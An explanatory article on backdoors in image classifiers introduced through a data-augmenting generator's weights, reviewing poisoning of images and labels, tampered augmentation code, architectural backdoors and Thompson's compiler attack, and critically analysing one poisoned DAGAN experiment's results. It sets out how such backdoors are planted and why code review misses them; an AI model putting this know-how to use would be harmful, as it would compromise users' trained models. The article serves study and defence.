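# Backdoors hidden in a data-augmenting generator's weights: what inspection can and cannot find

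## Backdoors, data augmentation and generators

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into classes, such as types of road sign. It learns from labelled examples, and people who have too few often make more with a *generator*, a second network that produces new images. Suppose a user downloads a generator from a public website, makes a few thousand images with it, and trains a classifier on both these and the original images. The classifier does well on every test the user runs, but it gives the same wrong answer whenever a certain small pattern appears in the corner of a picture. This behaviour came from the generator's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what a network does, which are stored in a separate file from the code. Nobody wrote it into the user's code or the code that came with the generator.

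Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built a generator of this kind in *Augmentation Backdoors* and trained classifiers on its output. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the *trigger*, which here is the small pattern. A backdoored classifier assigns any input carrying the trigger to the *target class*. The *downstream classifier* is the model that the user trains on the generator's images.

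### Planting a backdoor with mislabelled digits

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three in a colour image). The network combines these numbers with its weights, layer after layer, and ends with one probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training is a search for weights that make the answers agree with the labels. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write it as the problem of finding the weights Θ that make this sum as small as possible:

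Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ is its label, F(xᵢ; Θ) is the network's prediction, and L is the loss, a number that grows with the distance between prediction and label. Any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the labels lowers the sum. A speck in the corner can do this as well as the slant of a pen stroke, because the formula has no term for what a seven looks like.

Gu and colleagues exploited this with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In a simplified version of their attack, the attacker copies some of the training images, lights up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, labels all the copies "zero", and adds them to the training set. If one of the copied images is a seven, the original is still in the set with its proper label, so training has to find weights that classify the plain seven as a seven and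 the seven with the bright pixel as a zero. This is easy because that corner is dark in every ordinary image in the collection, so the bright pixel never gives a false signal. The pixel is the trigger and zero is the target class.

Gu and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they relabelled triggered copies of a single digit as another digit, for all 90 possible pairs. In the other, they relabelled each triggered digit as the next digit up. They had first imagined using two networks, one to classify the digit and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker cannot build this if the user has fixed the network's structure. But training on the altered data produced something similar inside the ordinary network, where a few of the small pattern detectors in the first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger.

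Two numbers describe the result of such an attack. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that a classifier gets right. *Attack success rate*, which Rance and colleagues call trigger accuracy, is the share of test images with the trigger that the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. That label can differ between images, as in the next-digit version of the attack. In the next-digit experiment, the honest network averaged 99.50% clean accuracy, and the backdoored network reached 99.52%. The backdoored network's attack success rate was 99.44%.

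An attack success rate means little without a baseline. When Rance and colleagues tested a digit classifier without a backdoor on altered images, with zero as the target class, the attack success rate was 9.84%, presumably because about a tenth of the digits were already zeros. So a rate of 10% on a ten-class problem may not be evidence of an attack.

A backdoored model can pass an ordinary test because the test images don't carry the trigger. A careful user holds back some labelled images, runs the finished classifier on them, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. This measures clean accuracy but doesn't test for the planted behaviour. In the digit experiment, the user would have seen about 48 mistakes in every 10,000 images, compared with 50 for an honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack on jointly trained models, which made one class fail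 99% of the time. A test on held-back images would probably have exposed that attack. A user who knew the trigger could stamp it on the test images and measure the attack success rate directly, but the user has no reason to suspect that particular pattern among all the possible ones.

Digits are a toy problem, and a bright pixel in a fixed corner is about the easiest trigger a network could learn, so Gu and colleagues next used photographs of American road signs. One of their triggers was a yellow square the size of a sticky note. Average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, and the network classified over 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

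How much the attack increases errors on clean images depends on the *poison share*, the fraction of a set of images that carries the trigger. As Gu and colleagues raised this share in the digit experiments, errors on clean images rose and errors on triggered ones fell. A share of 10% was enough for the attack to work.

### From flips and crops to generated images

In *BadNets*, the attacker controls the training or supplies an already trained classifier. Data augmentation, which means enlarging a training set by making new examples from existing ones, gives attackers another way to attack. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, trace it to the digit-reading networks of the 1990s, whose builders slightly shifted and rotated the training images. Random crops and mirror images were later a key part of training AlexNet, the 2012 network that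 did much to establish deep learning in image recognition. Some later, more elaborate methods blank out part of an image or blend two images.

The older methods assume that the change leaves the class as it was. A handwritten letter remains the same letter if it moves a little to the left or if its strokes get thicker, so the altered copy can keep the original's label. Which changes are safe depends on the task, and somebody has to know this in advance. Turning an image upside down, for example, can change a six into a nine. These methods also add limited variety, since a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows the same dog on the same sofa.

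Generators can go further, since they can produce a different dog. But *Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (Goldfeder, Kaliyur and colleagues, 2026) describes rotations, crops and flips as still fundamental to the best augmentation pipelines, and generated images as still inferior to real ones for training. Errors in generated images, such as badly drawn fingers, can pass into the model trained on them. Generators are most attractive where real examples are scarce. Li and colleagues found that some people add generated images to the real ones, while others randomly replace real images with generated ones during training. Either way, a generated image counts in the sum above just as a photograph does.

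### How generators make images

The first generators that people used widely for augmentation were *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image. The other network, the discriminator D (later work often says *critic*), takes an image and returns the probability that it is a real one from the training data. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts D so that it separates real images from generated ones more reliably, and the next adjusts G so that D separates them less reliably. Both steps concern the same quantity, which D's training pushes up and G's pushes down:

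E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The first average runs over real images x and the second over random inputs z. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side forcing the other to improve. They prove that under ideal conditions training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and D's best output is then one half for every image. Real training falls short of this. G commonly fails by turning many different random inputs into nearly the same image, a serious defect in a tool for adding variety.

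A plain GAN starts from random numbers alone. *Data Augmentation Generative Adversarial Networks* (Antoniou, Storkey and Edwards, 2017) describes the *data augmentation GAN*, or DAGAN, which also takes an existing image and returns a new image of the same class. One part of the generator compresses the existing image into a short list of numbers, and a second part builds a picture from that list and random numbers. Different random numbers give different pictures, so a single handwritten letter can yield as many variants as the user likes.

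The critic in a DAGAN sees either two real images of the same class or a real image and the one the generator made from it, and is trained to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Because the critic sees the original, and two real examples are never identical, it can detect a generator that merely copies its input. Neither network receives the class label, so the generator has to learn kinds of variation that hold across classes, and it can be applied to classes absent from its training. Antoniou and colleagues trained the generator on 1,200 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in many alphabets, and then used it on new characters. Adding the generated images raised a classifier's accuracy from 69% to 82% with five real examples of each character, and from 82% to 87% with fifteen. These classifiers also received a flag marking each image as real or generated, which was crucial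 to getting the full benefit.

*Diffusion models* have since overtaken GANs at producing realistic pictures. The version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, presented works by learning to undo damage. Take a training image x₀ and add a little random noise to it, a thousand times over, until only noise is left. There is a shortcut to any step t along the way:

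xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise and aₜ is a fixed number that falls from almost one at the first step to almost zero at the last. During training the network receives the noisy image xₜ and the step number t, and has to predict ε. The loss is the squared difference between its guess and the noise that actually went in. To make a new image one starts from pure noise, lets the network estimate the noise in it, removes a small part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until a clean picture emerges. Later methods need far fewer steps.

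Many diffusion models also accept a class name or a line of text, such as "a photo of a cat", to steer the result. Like a DAGAN, a diffusion model can start from a real image. The user adds noise only part of the way, and the model works back from there. The more noise the user adds, the more the result can differ from the original.

In all these arrangements the label of a generated image comes from the request. An image that a DAGAN makes from a seven gets the label "seven", and one that a diffusion model makes for the prompt "stop sign" goes into the stop-sign folder. The method is cheap largely because nobody has to look at the images to label them. This also lets whoever trained the generator decide which images end up under each label.

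### What the attacker can and cannot do

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a backdoor can pass from a diffusion model to a classifier trained on its images. The attacker publishes a generator that behaves normally for most classes but puts a trigger into the images it makes for the target class. A user downloads the generator and trains a classifier on its synthetic images, perhaps with some real images mixed in. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with the target class. When the attacker later shows it some other object with the trigger attached, it predicts the target class.

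After publishing the generator, the attacker does nothing until that last step and has no access to the user's original images and labels, the training code or the classifier. In Rance and colleagues' version, the malicious component processes single images during augmentation and receives no information about the model during training. The attacker in *BadNets* had much more control, and could alter the labels, change the training settings or even set the classifier's weights by hand.

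Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, studied a different attack with a similar name, in which a generator works normally on ordinary random numbers but produces an image of the attacker's choosing when it receives one special input. The trigger acts on the generator, and to set it off the attacker must control or predict the random numbers on the victim's machine. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, object that attackers have no such access, so these attacks have little practical value. Both they and Lu and colleagues describe a threat in which the generator produces tainted images during normal use, without any special input, and the trigger acts only on the downstream classifier.

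Working at such a distance, the attacker cannot check whether the backdoor worked and does not decide how many generated images the user will mix in. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, half of the training set is generated, and every generated image of one class carries the trigger. Poisoned images then make up 5% of the whole set, and less if the user relies more on real images. The attacker also cannot write false labels, which the digit attack required. Rance and colleagues solved this by training a DAGAN to turn some images of one digit into triggered images of another, so that the user's correct label for the original digit was attached to an image of the wrong one. Lu and colleagues keep the image true to its label and only add the trigger.

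Most of the evidence that backdoors spread this way comes from diffusion models. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the findings apply to flow-based generators, a related family that turns noise into an image along a continuous path.

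## What it means for a backdoor to be absent from the code

An attacker can tamper with many parts of a training pipeline besides the source code, including the images, their labels, any files that the code loads, and the software that prepares the finished model to run on a phone or a server. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) mapped where in the pipeline an attacker could insert a backdoor and where a defender could look for one. They concluded that defenders can reliably find some backdoors only at the stage where the attacker inserted them. A review of the source code covers one part of the pipeline, so its value depends on where the attacker inserted the backdoor.

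### Altered images and altered labels

Many backdoors are absent from the code. The program that trains a classifier on Gu and colleagues' poisoned digits can be ordinary. A reviewer could read all of it and find nothing, because the backdoor comes from the altered, mislabelled images in the dataset.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, as Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They first trained a classifier on openly poisoned images and recorded how its weights changed. Then they searched for labels that would make clean images change the weights in nearly the same way, and kept the wrong labels that the search favoured most strongly. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Changing 1,000 labels gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy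 by 1.8%. The trigger, a pattern of waves across the picture, appeared in none of the training images. Relabelling the images that most resembled the trigger worked less well, so resemblance alone does not explain which labels the search chose.

A person who checked the code and every image would still miss this attack, because the evidence is in the labels. That evidence is weak, because many datasets are labeled by low-paid strangers on crowd-sourcing sites, who also make honest mistakes.

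### Changes to the augmentation code

Rance and colleagues built two attacks besides the poisoned generator, both in the augmentation code. The dataset on the user's disk stays clean because the tampering happens only while the program runs. In the simpler attack, the routine picks some images at random, rotates them by 45 degrees as the trigger, and changes their labels to the target class. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was 94.66%, compared with 94.43% without an attack. Blurring the images or inverting their colours worked about as well, while flipping them vertically lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

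A reviewer would see a routine that alters pictures and overwrites their labels. Legitimate augmentation methods also change labels, so this alone would not reveal an attack. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one picture into another and combines their labels. When Rance and colleagues used CutMix as the trigger, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was above 99%. To catch that version, a reviewer would have to work out whether the new labels were correct.

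A user could also easily set off a rotation trigger by accident. After training with rotations, they might naturally test the classifier on tilted photographs, and would probably see it assign nearly all of them to the same class.

The other attack changes no labels and produces no odd-looking images. It uses AugMix, a method that applies random chains of simple changes to an image and blends the results with the original in random proportions. During training, a batch of images affects the classifier through its *gradient*, the list of adjustments to the weights that would lower the loss on that batch. Two batches with the same gradient therefore have the same effect, even if one carries triggers and false labels and the other is clean. An earlier attack by Shumailov and colleagues exploited this by reordering clean images. Rance and colleagues instead replaced AugMix's random choices with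 deliberate ones, which make this distance as small as possible:

‖ g(poisoned batch) − g(augmented clean batch) ‖

Here g is the gradient. The routine has no access to the user's classifier, so it trains its own stand-in and computes the gradients on that. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate ranged from 84.73% to 95.77%, compared with 11% to 14% without the attack. Clean accuracy, normally about 84%, fell by 4 to 5 points.

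The augmented images are ordinary AugMix pictures with correct labels. The backdoor is much more visible in the code, where a routine that should only draw random numbers trains a second classifier and runs a search. Rance and colleagues write that carefully reading the source code could reveal the backdoor, and the search also takes a noticeable amount of time.

*Flareon* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022) needed only a few extra lines in the augmentation step. The added code shifts an image's pixels no further than to a neighbouring pixel, in a pattern that depends on the image's class. Most training pictures of cars get the car pattern, most pictures of dogs get the dog pattern, and all the labels stay correct. The classifier learns to rely on the patterns. If an attacker later applies the car pattern to a photograph of a dog, the classifier classifies it as a car. Because each class has its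 own pattern, an attacker can target any class.

According to Qin and colleagues, the classifier relies on such a faint pattern as a shortcut, because the honest augmentation that runs before their code makes the real features of objects harder to learn, while the pattern remains easy to learn. The experiments in *Flareon* fit this explanation. With strong honest augmentation and the pattern on 80% of the training images, the classifier reached 95.35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.14% without the attack, and the attack success rate was 94.12%. Without the honest augmentation, clean accuracy was only 78.23% and the attack success rate was 65.91%.

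Each of the added lines looks like routine image processing, but together they use the label to decide how to distort the image. Rotating or cropping an image doesn't require the label. A reviewer who asked why the code uses it would be close to finding the backdoor, though real reviewers may not ask.

### Backdoors in the architecture

A network's *architecture* is the set of layers it has and how they connect. Programmers write the architecture as code, and training then supplies the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) put a backdoor in the architecture. They added a connection that carries the raw image past most of the network to a late layer. Fixed arithmetic along this connection turns the image into numbers that are close to zero unless a small checkerboard is present, in which case they are very large. These large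 numbers overwhelm whatever the rest of the network has computed about the image.

None of this arithmetic uses learned weights, so the backdoor survives if the user discards the attacker's weights and retrains the network from scratch. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this by training backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, wiping the weights, and retraining on photographs of celebrities. This removed the backdoors that had been in the weights, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing whenever the checkerboard was present. One network identified every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith. The attacker hadn't chosen that label, because someone who doesn't know what the final weights will be can make this kind of network fail but can't make it choose a particular class.

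This backdoor is visible in the code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that it needs a path from the input to the output that bypasses the learned layers, and that a user could reject any architecture with such a path. In practice, a reviewer may need more judgement than that. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) note in their survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, that connections skipping layers are also common in networks without backdoors, and that automatically designed architectures have many of them.

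Some attacks divide the backdoor between the code and the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) altered models that handle both pictures and text. The code that defines the model checks for a trigger word, but the numbers it then adds to the model's internal calculations are in the weights file. A reviewer could see from the code that something happens when the word appears, but would have to run the model to learn what.

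### Why the code is the same for a clean and a poisoned generator

The code that comes with a generator builds the network, loads its weights from a file and runs it. If an attacker replaces the clean weights file with a poisoned one, the code stays the same.

A much smaller program has the same property. Suppose it processes one corner pixel by the rule

output = w × input + b

and reads w and b from a file. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white. If the file contains w = 1 and b = 0, the program leaves the pixel alone. If it contains w = 0 and b = 1, the pixel comes out white in every image. Nobody can tell which will happen by reading the program, however carefully, because the program is correct in both cases and the difference is in the file. A generator is a long chain of such rules, often with millions of numbers, and with simple steps in between that let the result depend on the whole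 picture. It can therefore add a white pixel to the images of one class and leave the others alone.

A reviewer can still learn from the code that the program depends on a file and where that file comes from. Opening the file shows only a very long list of numbers, none of which means much by itself. Even if the publisher supplied the script that trained the generator, a reviewer couldn't use it to rule out a backdoor. Rance and colleagues created the backdoor through the examples they trained their generator on, so much of the training code could be ordinary. A publisher could also release a harmless script alongside a file that the script didn't produce.

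All this assumes that the file contains only weights. Some formats, such as ONNX, also store the architecture, and a tampered export tool can add a hidden branch to it that isn't in the source code. A program can search for this branch because it is part of the model's structure. Childress and colleagues describe a commercial scanner that flagged a public file, SoccerTwos.onnx, as containing an architectural backdoor, although no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger such branches in practice. A poisoned generator needs no extra branch, so this kind of search would not detect it.

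The user of a poisoned generator is worse off than the user of a poisoned dataset in one respect. They can check their own images and labels and all of the code and find nothing wrong, because the bad images don't exist until the generator runs. Wiping the generator's weights would remove the backdoor, but also everything the generator had learned, and the user presumably downloaded it to avoid training one. The same holds for other kinds of generator. In the experiments in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (2026), the infected model was Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, which supplied training images for classifiers of many different designs.

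### Invisible in the code, invisible in the outputs, undetectable

Rance and colleagues describe the backdoor in their generator as "undetectable by inspection of its code". The last five words matter, because it would be easy to shorten this to "undetectable", which is a far stronger claim and doesn't follow. Nor does it follow that the backdoor is invisible in the generator's outputs. The attacks above show that a clean-looking program and clean-looking training data are separate matters:

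| Where the attacker worked | What the source code shows | What the training images and labels show |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Nothing unusual | Triggers and wrong labels |
| Labels only | Nothing unusual | Normal images, some with wrong labels |
| Augmentation code, rotation | A line that overwrites labels | Rotated images with wrong labels |
| Augmentation code, AugMix | A second classifier and a long search | Nothing unusual |
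| Augmentation code, Flareon | A distortion that depends on the label | Slightly warped images, correct labels |
| Architecture | An extra path through the network | Nothing unusual |
| Generator's weights | Nothing unusual | Triggers, on images that don't match their labels |

A careful reader of the code would have a good chance of catching the AugMix attack but no chance of catching the poisoned generator, while the reverse would be true for someone who looked through the training images. The last row describes Rance and colleagues' generator. The images from Lu and colleagues' generator do match their labels, but they must still contain the trigger in some form for the classifier to learn it.

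A backdoor is undetectable by any means only if tests on the model itself also cannot find it. Researchers distinguish *black-box inspection*, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, from *white-box inspection*, which also uses its weights and structure. Hiding a backdoor in the weights keeps it out of the source code but leaves it open to white-box inspection. Whether an examiner could recognise it there is a hard question that its location alone doesn't answer. Clifford and colleagues cite cryptographers' work on specially constructed backdoors that nobody could feasibly detect even with access to the weights. That result depends on the construction and doesn't extend to an ordinary poisoned generator.

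Clifford and colleagues describe an attack in which the tool that compiles a finished model for a particular device inserts the backdoor. They claim only that the backdoor is undetectable to black-box inspection, because the trigger is so specific that it would almost never occur by chance and a defender could not search for it. They say a defender might still find the backdoor in the compiled machine code.

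### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have known since the 1970s that clean source code can produce a backdoored program. The classic account is Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, the file of instructions that the machine runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. The login program's source code stayed clean, but even a quick look at the compiler's source code would have revealed the trick.

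So Thompson also made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations to the new binary whenever it compiled that code. The C compiler is written in C, and each new version is compiled with the old one. Once Thompson had compiled the altered source, he could delete the alterations from it. From then on, clean source code for the compiler produced a backdoored compiler, which produced a backdoored login program, with "no trace in source anywhere".

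Russ Cox obtained the original code from Thompson and ran it for *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023). The code was 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the backdoored one 12,918. When Cox compiled the clean source with the backdoored compiler, the result was again 12,918 bytes.

Thompson concluded that no amount of source-code checking protects people from code they can't trust. This carries over well to a generator, since in both cases the source is clean and the behaviour comes from another file. But a compiler's source specifies what an untampered binary should do, so a defender has something to compare a suspect binary with. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), a post on Bruce Schneier's site, describes a defence that relies on this, David A. Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling*. The defender compiles the compiler's source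 with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and checks whether the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit. A generator's code doesn't determine its weights in this way. Two untampered training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering.

Unlike the poisoned generator, Thompson's backdoor also copied itself into every new compiler. The generator affects a classifier only through the training images, which is a weakness for the attacker because the user can open them. Thompson's backdoor had no such visible product, but Cox recounts on research!rsc that a group with an early version noticed something was wrong because a bug made their compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself.

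## How a generator's weights can carry a backdoor: the 2022 experiment

Rance and colleagues built a poisoned DAGAN, a network that takes a real image and generates a new one of the same class. They trained it to do this correctly for nine of the ten MNIST digits, but when given a 1, it sometimes generates something else. They presented the work in 2023 as a spotlight paper at a workshop on backdoors at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the same results for the generator as in the first version.

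### One image through the pipeline

Suppose the user's dataset contains a correctly labelled handwritten 1, and the user passes it to the generator to get an extra training example. The generator returns a picture of a 0 marked with a small pattern, the trigger. The user's program then gives this picture the original's label, as it does for every generated image. The training set now contains a 0 that carries the trigger and is labelled 1.

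The classifier also trains on plain zeros labelled 0, which the generator augments normally, and some plain ones labelled 1, so it learns that a round stroke alone means 0. Only the pattern can explain the label 1 in the triggered picture, so training adjusts the weights until a round stroke with the pattern counts as a 1. The attacker can then stamp the pattern on any image of a 0, and the classifier will probably answer 1. Gu and colleagues' attacker planted the same kind of rule by changing the label, whereas the poisoned generator changes the digit in the image.

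Rance and colleagues write that adding this behaviour to the generator's training set was enough for the generator to learn it. Without the attack, the genuine pairs used to train a DAGAN's critic are always two images of the same class. The attacker instead pairs some of the 1s with a triggered 0. The critic learns to accept these pairs as genuine, so the generator can produce a triggered 0 from a 1 without the critic rejecting it.

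### The formulas for the trigger and the label

The attacker stamps the trigger on an image with this formula:

T(x) = x · m + t · (1 − m)

Here x is the image, t is a picture of the trigger pattern, and m is a mask that holds a 0 or a 1 for every pixel. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The second term is zero where the mask is 1, which keeps the pixel of x, and the first term is zero where the mask is 0, which replaces it with the pixel of t. For example, if a row of four pixels has brightness 0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the mask is 1, 1, 0, 0, and the pattern is white (1) in the last two places, the result is 0, 0.8, 1, 1. Because the pattern fully replaces the original pixels, the trigger looks the same on every digit.

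The generator doesn't compute this formula when the user runs it, and its code contains no mask. Its weights have to reproduce the trigger pattern the way they reproduce a pen stroke, and the copy may be imperfect. The attack therefore works only if a classifier trained on the generator's copies of the trigger also responds when the attacker adds the exact pattern to an image.

A second function, F, gives the label that a triggered picture should have. For the attack described above, F(0) = 1 and every other digit keeps its own label. The formula in the 2022 version reverses this, giving F(1) = 0. Rance and colleagues repeated it in the workshop version, but it must be a slip. For an input labelled 1, the generator must produce a triggered picture to which F gives the label 1. Under the printed formula no such picture exists, because F changes 1 to 0 and leaves every other label unchanged.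 The text and sample images in both versions show a 1 going in and a triggered 0 coming out. Their conference slides describe the same direction in words and add that the picture receives the original label.

Because F leaves the other digits unchanged, this attack targets only zeros, and a 7 with the trigger should still be classified as a 7. It may not be, because the classifier never trains on a triggered 7 and might have learned that the pattern means 1 on any digit. The published tables don't report this case separately.

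The last quantity, p, is the probability that a 1 in the generator's training data is paired with a triggered 0 instead of an ordinary 1. It differs from the poison share because only about a tenth of MNIST's images are 1s. At p = 0.5, a generator that reproduced the split exactly would put the trigger on about 5% of the images it made from the whole dataset.

### Results on digits and on rare characters

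Rance and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of generators with three values of p. They used MNIST and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Generator | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: attack success rate | Omniglot: clean accuracy | Omniglot: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25% | 0.00% | 84.14% | 0.00% |
| p = 0.25 | 75.91% | 38.60% | 53.10% | 73.33% |
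| p = 0.5 | 83.30% | 99.65% | 29.66% | 53.33% |
| p = 0.75 | 60.33% | 85.12% | 26.21% | 100.00% |

On MNIST the attack worked best at p = 0.5, where the classifier gave the attacker's label to 99.65% of triggered images. The baseline of 0.00% suggests that the test images were triggered zeros, which a clean classifier should not label as ones, so the 99.65% looks like a real effect of the backdoor. The 9.84% baseline for the rotation attack came from a different test.

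The backdoor made the classifier much less accurate on ordinary digits. It misclassified 1,670 of every 10,000, compared with 75 for the classifier without the backdoor. At p = 0.75, the backdoored classifier got about two in five wrong. Gu and colleagues' attack on the same digits caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

At p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the classifier also got worse at recognizing digits not involved in the attack, which the generator was supposed to handle correctly. Its accuracy fell by 23.34 and 38.92 points respectively. Zeros and ones, the two digits involved, make up about 21% of MNIST's test images, so getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by only about 21 points if the other digits were unaffected. At p = 0.5 accuracy fell by 15.95 points, and the published figures don't show which digits were affected.

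Omniglot has only 20 examples of each character, so it is closer to the situation in which people want a generator. Rance and colleagues kept 50 of its 1,623 characters, with 15 examples of each for training and five for testing. Clean accuracy fell sharply at every value of p. At p = 0.75, the classifier gave the attacker's label to every triggered image but recognised only about a quarter of the ordinary characters.

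The attack success rates on Omniglot seem to rest on very few images. They match 11, 8 and 15 successes out of 15, which would make the gap between 73.33% and 53.33% only three images. A clean accuracy of 84.14% isn't possible on 250 test images (fifty characters with five images each), because each image would be worth 0.4 points. All four clean accuracies do fit a test of 145 images. A test that size is enough to show that accuracy fell a long way, but the Omniglot figures are weak evidence of how p affects the attack.

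There is only one result per setting for each dataset, with no range over repeated runs. GANs trained from different random seeds can turn out quite differently, so some of the variation between the three values of p may be due to chance.

The table also has no row for a classifier trained on images from an honest DAGAN. The 99.25% in the first row equals the accuracy of the plain classifier in Rance and colleagues' other experiments, so the measured loss may combine the harm done by the backdoor with the harm done by replacing real digits with a DAGAN's images. Antoniou and colleagues found that honest DAGAN images help when real examples are scarce. But MNIST has 60,000 training images and the plain classifier was already right more than 99% of the time, so even an honest generator could add almost nothing and could easily have lowered accuracy. A user deciding whether to keep the generator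 would care only about the combined loss, but measuring the backdoor's own effect would require a comparison with an honest DAGAN.

### Why accuracy fell

Rance and colleagues suggest that the backdoor requires the generator to do something a DAGAN isn't meant to do. An unpoisoned DAGAN carries over features of its input, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes, and doesn't need to identify the digit. The poisoned generator has to recognise 1s, because only they trigger the backdoor, and then draw a 0 from scratch, with no 0 in the input to vary.

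This is plausible, and it could also explain the damage to other digits. The generator has to infer the class of its input from the pixels, and it will sometimes be wrong. For example, a 7 with a short bar looks a lot like a 1. If the generator mistakes it for a 1, a triggered 0 enters the training set with the label 7, which doesn't help the attacker and misleads the classifier. Rance and colleagues didn't count such errors, so this explanation remains a guess. They say that a different kind of GAN might lose less accuracy.

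Rance and colleagues offer a separate explanation for the effect of p on MNIST, an effect they call counter-intuitive. One would expect the lowest p to give the best clean accuracy and the highest p to give the best attack success rate, yet p = 0.5 was best on both. The generator's training data is contradictory, because some 1s lead to a plain 1 while other, very similar 1s lead to a triggered 0. The split is random, but they suggest that some features will by chance be more common on one side, and that the generator may use them to tell the two groups apart. It might, for example, add the trigger to the more slanted 1s but not to the upright ones. They think the generator can learn both behaviours when the split is even, but that with an uneven split it probably adds the trigger either always or never, and the remaining quarter of the 1s only disrupts its training.

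The results support a weaker version of this claim. If the generator had never added the trigger at p = 0.25, the classifier would not have been trained on any images with the trigger, and the attack success rate should have been close to zero. It was 38.60%, so the generator more likely added the trigger rarely than never. If the generator had always added the trigger at p = 0.75, the classifier would have been trained on no plain 1s. It would then probably have misclassified most of the plain 1s in the test, which are about 11% of the images. This could explain part of the 39-point drop, but not most of it.

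The pattern was different on Omniglot. Clean accuracy fell steadily as p rose, and the attack success rate was lowest at p = 0.5. With so few test images, it's hard to tell whether the explanation fails on Omniglot or chance hid the effect.

### What the user would notice

A user who trained one classifier without the generator and another with it would see accuracy on MNIST drop from 99% to at most 83%. Since augmentation is supposed to raise accuracy, they would presumably discard the generator. They would probably conclude that it was badly made, because low accuracy isn't evidence of a backdoor and many generators without backdoors produce poor images, but discarding it would still stop the attack.

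Qin and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the 2022 experiment, list what a practical attack through augmentation code would have to achieve. The training images and labels should pass human inspection, and the attack should add little computation, reduce clean accuracy only slightly, and work whatever classifier and settings the user chooses. By these criteria, the poisoned DAGAN does well only on computation, because it should run as fast as a clean generator of the same design. It fails on accuracy, and its images don't match their labels. There is also little evidence about whether it works across classifiers and settings, because Rance and colleagues used one classifier design for each dataset, and all the images were greyscale and 28 pixels wide.

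The 2022 experiment also trained its classifiers only on the generator's output, whereas many users would train on the original images too. Those images would add many correctly labelled zeros and ones, so clean accuracy would presumably fall less. They would also lower the share of poisoned examples, which might weaken the attack. The experiment varied only p, so it did not test the attack on such a mixture.

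Sending a backdoor through a generator doesn't have to cause such a large loss of accuracy. Lu and colleagues, whose diffusion model doesn't have to turn one class into another, lost only a third of a percentage point on CIFAR-10 in one of their experiments. They describe their work as the first to examine a generative data pipeline as the channel for a backdoor, but Rance and colleagues had sent one through a GAN three years earlier, and their 99.65% result on MNIST established that the channel exists.

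The generator can also interfere with attempts to repair the classifier. One way to remove a backdoor is to train the classifier further on images from a trusted source. In the workshop version, Rance and colleagues point out that this may not help if the trusted images go through the same malicious augmentation, because the augmentation will poison them too. The user would first have to suspect the augmentation and switch it off. Rance and colleagues tried three published repair methods on their rotation attack. Two left the attack success rate at 100%, and the third cut it to 9.11%. They report no such test for the poisoned DAGAN.

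### An unchanged label and a correct label

Rance and colleagues call their attack *clean-label*, meaning that they do not modify the labels. No step in the pipeline overwrites a label, and each generated image receives the true class of the image it came from. A user who compared the labels before and after augmentation would find no difference.

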